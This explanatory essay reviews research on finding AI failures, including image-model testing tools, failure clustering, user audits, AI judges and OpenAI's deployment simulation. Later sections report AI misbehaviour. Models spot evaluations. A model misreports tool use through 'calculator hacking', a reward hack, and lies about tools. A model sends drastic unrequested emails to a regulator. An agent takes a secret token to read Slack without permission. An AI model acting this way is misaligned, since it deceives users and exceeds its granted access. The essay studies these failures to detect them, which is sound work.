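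E_{x∼P(X|t)}[test(x) fails] ≫ E_{x∼P(X)}[test(x) fails]

The left side is the model's failure rate on images that fit the topic, and the right side is its failure rate on images in general. If a detector misses 30% of stop signs under snow but only 1% of stop signs overall, "stop sign in snow" is a bug. This is close to the definition of a failure group, and a topic only counts if the model also fails on new images that fit its description. The formula doesn't include how common the topic is, so a topic can count as a bug even if no user ever photographs it.

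A person starts the search by typing a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same mathematical space, finds images close to the topic in that space. The model being tested processes these images, and the person marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic. Images that are unrealistic for the intended use also count as off-topic.

For the next round, AdaVision draws up to three of the labelled images at random, with probabilities proportional to

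α = 1 − y · s

where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the target model's confidence. An error made with full confidence gets a weight of 2, an error at 0.5 gets 1.5, and a fully confident correct answer gets 0. The program blends the chosen images' representations and picks a random point between that blend and the words of the topic. It then retrieves the images closest to that point. The results therefore look like the confident failures found so far but still relate to stop signs. Small classifiers learn from the person's labels after every round, in less than a second, and move likely failures to the top of the list.

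When a topic stops producing useful results, GPT-3 suggests others. It completes prompts such as "List some conditions a stop sign could be in that would make it hard to see", then suggests more topics based on those answers and on the topics with the highest failure rates so far. The person chooses which ones to try.

Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight looked for errors in a captioning model that would seriously mislead a blind user. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same amount of time with a plain version, which had text search and showed the model's outputs but did not learn from the labels or suggest topics.

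People found nearly twice as many failures with the full version of AdaVision as with the plain version. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning, all statistically significant. Participants also had to find topics with at least eight or ten failures. Of the 40 participants, 28 found at least one such topic with the full version, compared with 16 with the plain version, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. The detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly hidden by snow, and the classifier labeled kitchen countertops as microwaves when no microwave was there.

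These participants had a plain search tool for comparison, so the study measures fairly directly how much it helps to use failures to guide the search. Its baseline is also stronger than those in the AdaTest studies, where the comparison tools had no helper model.

Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a model's errors on a fixed set of labelled photos and writes a caption for each group. They took 30 topics from each method, covering six kinds of object, and measured how often a large image classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on new images that matched each description. The failure rate was 28.5% for AdaVision's topics, 8.6% and 7.3% for two versions of Domino that wrote captions in different ways, and 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". The Domino rates exclude captions that were nonsensical or did not mention the object,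 such as "a photo of setup by banana", which made up 62% of the captions in one version and 33% in the other.

The comparison favours AdaVision in some ways. Gao and colleagues chose the five topics per object in which users had found the most failures, and they drew the new images from the collection that AdaVision searches, using the same retrieval model. Domino had only about five errors per object to sort into five groups, because the standard ImageNet validation set has 50 photos of each object and ViT-H/14 classified about 90% of the bananas and brooms correctly. Much of AdaVision's advantage may therefore come from its access to more images, as well as from the person who checks whether a description makes sense.

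LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well, but it may not suit medical or satellite images. A hospital testing a scan reader, for example, would need its own image collection. CLIP also retrieves images less reliably as descriptions become more complex.

### Whose ideas get tested

A search that moves from one failure to similar ones may stay close to where it began. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of AdaTest in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They called the tool largely system-driven and said its suggestions were likely to lack diversity.

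Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) tested this worry in *Beyond Testers' Biases*. Their tool, Weaver, uses a language model to list possible topics before anyone writes tests. The tester enters a starting concept, such as "online toxicity", and the model answers questions about it, including what types there are and how people do it. Weaver then shows ten of the resulting concepts, chosen to be relevant but different from one another. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT recognised opinions on feminism and climate change, spending half an hour with Weaver and half an hour with a rebuilt version of AdaTest.

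With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, which fell into 47.7% more clusters. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already visited. Yet they found failures at the same rate with both tools, 0.44 per minute. Anyone who had measured only failures per minute would have concluded that the tools were equally good. (Selecting a concept from a list is easier than inventing one, so the gain in concepts partly reflects the design of the tool.)

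Weaver also influenced which topics people explored. Those who used it rarely explored topics such as women in science and engineering, which came up more often without it. The model's lists covered 91% of the concepts that people had named in earlier work or without the tool. Some of the missing concepts were very specific, and others combined two concepts, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. The hospital's failure also combines two concepts, an accent and background noise.

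Language models also tend to give generic answers to broad questions. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) notes that models asked for AI risks often name privacy or bias and overlook subtle harms specific to a field. One of Yang and colleagues' practitioners, who was building a tool to explain computer code, got generic suggestions until asking about the difficulties that novice programmers have with data visualisation code.

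But a model's suggestions can also broaden the tests people try. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners described imaginary users, or themselves, and a helper model rewrote test prompts to suit each description. All 11 were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have tried those directions themselves. Relying on one helper model could still narrow a team's tests, because a suggestion that is new to each person may be the same for all of them. The team could then have less variety than its members feel they have.

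One remedy may be to have the model ask questions before it makes suggestions. In an experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose model asked them questions developed a more diverse set of product ideas than people whose model took the lead. Their ideas were also more varied after the conversation than before it. Inventing products differs from finding failures, but a testing tool could easily begin the same way, for example by asking a nurse what went wrong last week.

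### Tests for chatbots and agents

AdaTest was first used mostly on models that label sentences. Many current systems are general language models that a company adapts by writing instructions, and the writers are often unsure what they want until they see a bad answer. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) adapts the testing loop to this situation.

In one tool, a helper model reads the current instructions and writes test inputs for which they are ambiguous. For example, a banking chatbot told to discuss only finance might be asked about managing a credit score while looking for a job. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the person testing it marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, such as "questions about credit scores are always in scope". The helper model then writes three similar questions to check whether the reason applies beyond this case. If it does, the tool proposes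 a new line for the instructions and reruns every test collected so far. An AI judge rates the new answers first, and the person can overrule its ratings.

Sixteen students in South Korea wrote moderation rules for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, using the tool for one and a plain editor for the other. With the tool, 51.9% of the tests they added exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% of those they wrote unaided. Lee and Kahng also checked the results on 20 comments per site from real websites, which the students labelled according to their own intentions. Agreement between the model and the student, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and wrongly flagged comments), was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without. The improvement carried over to real comments, which partly answers the objection that invented tests may not resemble real use. However, the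 students got help with the instructions as well as the tests, so the study can't show how much the tests alone contributed.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, need longer tests that simulate a whole situation, because their mistakes may appear only after many steps. Petri, a widely used auditing tool, builds these situations automatically. A person writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then plays the users and invents the results of the target model's tool calls, often over dozens of turns, and an AI judge scores the transcript. Unlike in AdaTest, no person approves each test, so the scenario can become implausible without anyone stopping it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor elicits can also depend on the background material it receives.

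The main difficulty with such tests is now making them realistic, because some models can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which target models compared Petri transcripts with real ones and judged the Petri transcript less realistic 95% of the time.

The researchers' own method has a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's moves before the auditor makes it. The auditor revises the move, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. A model that could not tell audits from real use would pick the audit as the more realistic transcript half the time. With the new method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 in 6%, up from 1%. For coding tasks, the researchers also placed the target model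 inside the software that programmers use. This raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

More realistic tests also revealed different failures. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this in contrived situations that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The realistic audits did not produce that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 looked worse in the realistic audits because it more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. In the ordinary audits, the requests were openly harmful and it refused them.

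Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits, with 235 turns spread over several branches instead of 30. The worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than the realistic audits, but it was much less like real use. A team that judged its auditor by the number or severity of failures it found would choose the longer audits and learn less about the failures its users are likely to encounter.

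## From scattered errors to a failure pattern that can be named

Any search method gives a team a list of single failures, and each failure fits many descriptions. Suppose the hospital's recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" in one note where the nurse said "fifteen". The nurse has the affected accent, an alarm was sounding, the microphone was old, it was three in the morning, and the two words sound alike. Each of these facts could place the error in a different failure group that needs a different repair. The error may also belong to no group, since the recogniser gets about one word in twenty wrong for everybody.

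A failure group has to meet three requirements before anyone acts on it. It must be recognisable, so that two people given only its description would sort new recordings in nearly the same way. It must predict failures, so that the high error rate recurs on new recordings that fit the description. And it must matter for the use at hand, because it is common or its errors do harm. If the recogniser always misspells a drug that the hospital no longer stocks, the group meets the first two requirements but isn't worth fixing.

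A good description of a failure is useful even before the system is repaired. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people classified reviews, satellite images or birds. Some had an AI's help, and some of those also saw short statements of how accurate the AI was on two groups of inputs where it did badly. These statements could raise accuracy because people corrected the AI's errors in the groups described and relied on it more elsewhere. The benefit depended on whether people could have spotted the failure without the statements, and on whether they knew the right answer once warned.

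### Grouping errors automatically

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of inputs that a model fails on, without anyone having to guess the groups beforehand. They use labelled inputs that the model did not train on. A program turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then looks for sets of inputs that lie close together and that the model often gets wrong. One simple way is to add the model's error to each vector as an extra number, which puts misclassified photos further from correctly classified ones.

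Each cluster still needs a description, which a person usually writes after looking through its top members for what they share. *Domino* (2022) automates this step by choosing phrases that lie near the cluster in an embedding space shared by text and images, such as CLIP's. It also produced descriptions for medical images and recordings of brain activity, and some descriptions of the recordings mentioned the patients' young age.

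Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the clusters lead people to true conclusions. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos, then collected 20 clusters of its errors from Domino, 20 from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and 20 random samples of errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students looked at up to 20 photos per set and described where they thought the model did badly. Three students saw each set, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers gathered photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photos to judge 136 of the descriptions.

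| What the students saw | Descriptions that were correct | Photos that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino clusters | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Its clusters look more useful here than in the comparison with AdaVision, where a program wrote the descriptions and many made no sense.

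The students found the clusters from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but this did not show that their descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than cluster descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%). All three students wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters, and they wrote three different ones for 30%.

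A tidy cluster can mislead because the algorithm looks for errors. Suppose a collection has 200 photos of skis half buried in snow, and the model misses the skis in 20 of them, a 10% miss rate that is no worse than usual. An algorithm that prefers clusters full of errors may return just those 20. A person who sees them concludes that the model can't detect skis in snow. That description fits all 20 photos but is wrong, because the model found the skis in the other 180. The cluster has overfitted, meaning it reflects the particular errors in this collection rather than the model's general behavior. Several students asked to see more photos than the 20 they were shown, and one wanted to retrieve others to test a label. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing people counter-evidence, such as photos that fit their description but that the model got right.

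Clustering can also miss the failures that matter most. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) describes tests of Domino on data with known faults. In a set of coloured shapes, Domino missed the pink triangles, a combination absent from the training data. In one test on photos of faces, it returned clusters only from the largest ethnic group, so a team relying on it to look for bias would not have been directed to the minorities.

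*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) avoids part of the overfitting problem by analysing successes together with errors. Its system, Pandora, first clusters inputs by subject, such as kitchens or snowboarding. For each cluster, it then trains a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to predict success or failure. Each end point of the tree contains both successes and failures, so a developer can see the failure rate there and open the examples behind it.

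The researchers applied Pandora to a program that captions photos in three stages. A detector lists words for what the picture shows, a language model writes likely sentences from those words without seeing the picture, and a third component picks the sentence that fits best. Paid workers listed what each photo showed and corrected the output of each stage. Pandora's decision trees could therefore describe both the photos on which the program failed and the stage where the errors arose. Separate trees for different subjects predicted failures better than a single tree for all the photos.

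Combining human labels with a tree would suit the hospital. If people labelled a sample of recordings for accent and background noise, a tree could split on one and then the other to isolate the recordings with both. However, a tree tends to leave out a feature that is closely correlated with one it has already used. If most nurses with the accent worked on two wards, the tree might split on ward and leave out accent.

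### Nine failures in sixty

Clustering programs and decision trees both compare a great many possible groups, and some groups look bad by luck. Suppose 5% of all dictated notes contain a serious error. Someone examines 60 notes from night shifts on the heart ward and finds nine with a serious error, where three would be normal. If that ward's true rate were also 5%, the probability of nine or more would be

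P(X ≥ 9) = Σ_{k=9}^{60} C(60, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^{60−k} ≈ 0.003

That is strong evidence if the heart ward at night was the only group anyone had in mind. But suppose a program scanned 500 groups of 60 notes, made from combinations of ward, shift, microphone and speaker, and reported the worst. Even if every group had a true failure rate of 5%, about 1.4 groups would reach nine failures on average (500 × 0.0028). If the groups did not overlap, the chance that at least one would reach nine failures would be about 76%.

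A team can demand stronger evidence by using the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 500 groups and a total risk of 5%, the threshold for each group is 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001, which takes 12 failures in 60 to meet. But a group whose true failure rate is 15%, three times the normal rate, would reach 12 failures only about 18% of the time, so the team would discard most of the real problems of that size.

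Fresh cases are a better way to settle the matter. The team writes down the description, stops adjusting it, and draws 60 new notes that fit it, without looking at whether they contain errors. There is now one group to test, not 500. Seven or more failures would be enough, since luck alone produces that many only 3% of the time, and a group with a true rate of 15% would get there about four times in five. With 200 new notes, the team should expect about 10 failures if the first result was luck and about 30 if the rate really is 15%, which leaves little room for doubt. (If the scan produced three candidates, the team should correct for three tests.)

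The fresh notes also give a fairer estimate of how bad the problem is. The heart ward stood out because its failure count was high, and luck probably contributed to that. Even if the failure pattern is real, the ward's failure rate on new notes will probably be below the original 15%.

### Deblinder: starting from users' explanations

Users of a deployed system encounter cases that are missing from the labelled data, and they can often say what was unusual about them. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a tool for turning these explanations into tested failure groups. The failure reports are modelled on software bug reports. A programmer can sometimes find the faulty code from a single bug report, but a developer of an AI model needs many reports of the same problem to know that it is systematic.

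The main example was a model that detects whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses, as a passport kiosk might need to do. It was over 99% accurate. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at photos the model had got wrong and wrote a sentence on why they thought it had failed, for example that the glasses had no rims. This produced 163 reports. For a second model, which wrote captions, the workers explained how each caption was wrong, because the type of error was not obvious from the output.

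Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places them on a map, with phrases of similar meaning close together, so "frames" appears near "rims" and "helmet" near "hat". Phrases that appear in more reports are larger. A developer clicks on a phrase, reads the reports that contain it and groups those that seem to describe the same problem under a heading, such as "clear frames".

At this stage the heading is only a hypothesis. The reports cover only failures, so the model might do just as well on clear frames as on dark ones. The workers' explanations are also guesses. Perhaps the people with clear frames also wore their glasses low on the nose, and that position caused the errors. Deblinder lets the developer test both possibilities. The developer can search Flickr for new pictures of people in clear frames and count how many the model gets right. The developer can also edit a photo,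 for example by darkening only the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Ten practitioners, eight doctoral students and two company developers, tried the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark lenses and four suspected covered eyes. The practitioners agreed more than the students who looked at clusters of photos, but the practitioners had all read the same written explanations. Three were unsure how broad a group to name. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face", a choice that affects which new photos the team would collect.

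The researchers then tested whether the named groups helped with retraining. They added 673 photos from the most common groups, mainly clear frames and covered faces, to the training data of one version of the model. To another, they added 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses from the same image search. The version with targeted photos did better at almost every training set size they tried. Its advantage shrank as the original training set grew, perhaps because some 600 photos make little difference among 40,000 or more. The reported scores are for the general test set, so they do not show how much the model improved on clear frames in particular.

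The study also didn't test whether people notice failures, only how well they explain them, because the workers saw only photos that the researchers already knew the model had got wrong. The practitioners thought the approach would work poorly for data such as financial records, where most people can't tell what is wrong by looking.

### Sorting reports with language models

One developer can read 163 reports but not 100,000, so researchers have begun using language models to sort them. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a model reads written descriptions of errors one at a time and adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. Its groups matched those of human annotators much better than groups from ordinary vector clustering did. Giving a model all the descriptions in one prompt worked for small collections and strong models but failed for weaker models.

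The model sometimes merged groups that people had kept apart. In data about pizza orders, it combined "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" into "Entity Mislabeling". A restaurant would probably want a separate group for wrong toppings, since those are the errors customers notice.

The instructions given to the sorting model affect what it can find. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) has a model group failures by cause, ignoring topic and wording, and start a new group only when no existing one fits. That keeps the list short and useful for generating training examples, but it could hide a bias, because a group called "mishears numbers" might mix the errors of nurses with one accent with everyone else's. The prompt in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) asks for a flat list of categories that don't overlap, forbids vague ones such as "Other" and lets the model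 skip ambiguous cases. An unfamiliar kind of failure may well look ambiguous the first few times it appears, so a team using such a prompt should keep the skipped cases and have someone read them.

Models that sort errors can make the same mistake the students made with their clusters. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares several ways of describing a language model's failures. One gives GPT-4o only the questions the model got wrong and has it describe what they share. Another also includes the questions the model got right and has GPT-4o describe the difference. The second design is sounder, because a feature common to all the errors may be just as common among the successes. Finding the same groups every time, as *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports of its clusters, does not show that the groups are right, because a program can repeat the same mistake reliably.

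Many users never file a report but do tell the chatbot during the conversation that it misunderstood them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes how a language model can read whole conversations, extract such remarks and sort them by type. As its title indicates, the study treats these remarks as information that a model could not infer from the rest of the conversation. If so, the model should sort the remarks by what users said rather than by its own inferences about what went wrong.

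### Users who audit together

Sometimes users go beyond reporting problems and investigate a system themselves, which researchers call everyday algorithm auditing. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out that users have an advantage over outside experts, who may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm or fail to anticipate how people will use the system. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes how people without technical training audited the toxicity classifier Perspective API and found both the problems experts had already identified and some that nobody had flagged.

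In September 2020, a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's photo previews kept showing his face and cropping out a Black colleague's. Other users tested this by putting photos of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image, so that the preview had room for only one face, and then swapping their positions. The preview seemed to favour McConnell either way. The swap ruled out the explanation that the program simply preferred the top or the bottom of an image. But the test couldn't show how often the program did this with other faces, and people were more likely to share striking results. Researchers later measured the disparities systematically, and Twitter removed the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

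Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets from this case and three others. Some users proposed explanations or collected evidence, while others put the findings in a wider context, spread the news or expressed anger. Li and colleagues concluded that spreading the news and expressing anger seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities. This helps explain why public audits succeed, but it also means that the attention a failure receives is a poor measure of how strong the evidence for it is.

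In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in image search, and then to keep a diary for two weeks of anything similar they met online. The diaries contained 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 77 both attributed the problem to an algorithm and explained why it was harmful.

Personal experience strongly guided what people looked for. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of groups lacked different body types, and one in a lesbian partnership searched for lesbian weddings because they were tired of seeing only straight ones. Experience also misled some participants, who expected a certain bias and concluded that it was there on little or no evidence. When small groups discussed the reports in workshops, they asked useful questions about what was missing. For suspected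 gender bias in YouTube's recommendations, they asked about the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on. A reporting form could collect such details at the start.

### Who is missing from the reports

Even a careful analysis of reports covers only the people who send them. No one who volunteered for DeVos and colleagues' study described themselves as very conservative, and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers had invited every man who applied. Some participants thought poor search results were their own fault for not searching well enough. Another said they would not go out of their way to find someone to tell. People who think like this rarely appear in a database of complaints.

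Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what a team can conclude from reports in spite of this. Their test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

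Suppose a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users. If its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a given harm, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The test runs as reports arrive and corrects for the number of groups and the repeated checking.

The researchers tried the test on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The earliest flag would have come in February 2021, well before the studies that confirmed the pattern. But the test only finds who is affected by a known kind of harm, so someone already had to suspect myocarditis.

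The same formula shows how a group's higher error rate can go undetected. Suppose nurses with the affected accent make up 2% of the hospital's users and suffer three times the average rate of serious errors, but are only a third as likely to report each one. They then send 2% of the reports, the same as their share of users, so the test finds nothing. More reports of the same kind would not help. The hospital would have to listen to a random sample of recordings from nurses who have never complained, and ask those nurses how often they retype the recogniser's output.

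## AI judges that search real conversations for unlisted failures

Companies that run chatbots have records of conversations with users who never reported a problem. People can't read them all, but an AI judge can read a great many. It is hard to get the judge to notice a failure that nobody has described to it. One way to do this is to start from how users react.

### Starting from a worsening mood

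In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for failures without giving the judges a list of failures. The users had allowed the company to use their data. The judges first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. A correct answer can also upset someone, so the judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change. If it had, they explained what it was and quoted the evidence. Models then grouped these explanations into common themes.

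In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently gave the location and magnitude of a much weaker earthquake somewhere else. When the user questioned this several times, ChatGPT insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge had no independent record of the earthquake, but it concluded that ChatGPT should have been less certain because the user's account contradicted the answers and the sources were poor.

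Another user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet, to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to delete only some cells or the entire row. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup or asking for confirmation, and the user reported that all their data was gone. A judge reading only the request and the code could easily have approved the code, because the wrong assumption became apparent only when the user complained.

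Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Having the judge examine only these conversations makes the search more efficient, but it still misses many violations. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The judge would then examine 10,000 conversations with 200 violations and skip 90,000 with 900, so it could find at most 18% of the total.

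Sheahan tested the judges on real conversations and on others in which people had tried to provoke failures. Serious problems were more common in this test than in ordinary use. Judges and human experts scored the severity of the same cases from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of the older models o3 and o1. The three ranked in the same order on F1, mainly because the stronger judges found more of the real failures. Letting a judge think for longer helped less than using a better model. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this work.

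GPT-5 had written some of the replies it judged. Comparing its scores with the experts' offers some protection against leniency towards its own replies, because leniency would have moved its scores away from theirs. But the experts could have missed the same problems as GPT-5, and the comparison would not reveal those.

The judges also found, from the conversations alone, that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users had said in public. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown failures, because people already knew about these differences.

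### Forecasting failures before release

Judges that rely on users' reactions can find a failure only after someone has encountered it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a five-step replay method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, that searches for failures before release.

1. Sample. The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.

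2. Answer. The candidate model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service. It writes only one, because simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

3. Audit. An automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.

4. Freeze and forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies in which the judge finds a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

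5. Check. If the company releases the model, the same judge applies the same instructions to real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The search for unlisted failures takes place in the third step. From then on, the method measures only behaviours that somebody has named.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were mainly content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation,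 but they finalized them before anyone on the team looked at the results.

For comparison, they used a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI used to assess models before release, made up of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts involved extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so there was no basis for predicting a direction. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

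The forecast rates and the real ones had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are far more common than others and mostly stay that way. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

The table gives some of those figures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

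| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave early warning that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tools' results about three times as often as before. It also predicted a large drop in the rate of fabricated facts, but that rate rose. Across all 20 categories, its predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they were better).

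The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but the researchers could identify them only after release. A developer who sees a forecast of a large fall has to decide whether to believe it without knowing whether the category will be in this group.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaves as though it had searched the web. A user might therefore trust a figure because it seems to come from a source, when the model only calculated it. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

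Nobody was tracking this behaviour when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran GPT-5.1 on the openings of old conversations with GPT-5 and found that their automated audit would have revealed it before release. The old conversations only had to include the kinds of request that triggered the behaviour in GPT-5.1, not examples of the behaviour itself. A judge could then compare what GPT-5.1 had typed into the browser with what it told the user.

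OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests its audit's sensitivity only on calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and calls this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The test was also comparatively easy, since the researchers already knew about calculator hacking and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers concluded that none occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000.

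The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. A team relying on the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved while it was becoming three times as common. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. The users' messages were then the same kind as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspected that their software for generating replies differed from the live service's, and they have since fixed this.

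### From a study to routine use

By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method in its release reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol that produced no calculator hacking and no new class of misbehaviour. It also says OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks. Until it does them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the forecast of no calculator hacking is better than the 1.7 was.

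When the target model is an agent, the replay also has to reproduce its tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judge then tried to tell which of two continuations was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

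OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind on 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. The judge flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the task was to debug duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This difference qualifies an earlier result for ordinary chat, where GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests. The original coding traffic came from several models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. Astra's advantage remained after excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, but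 a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

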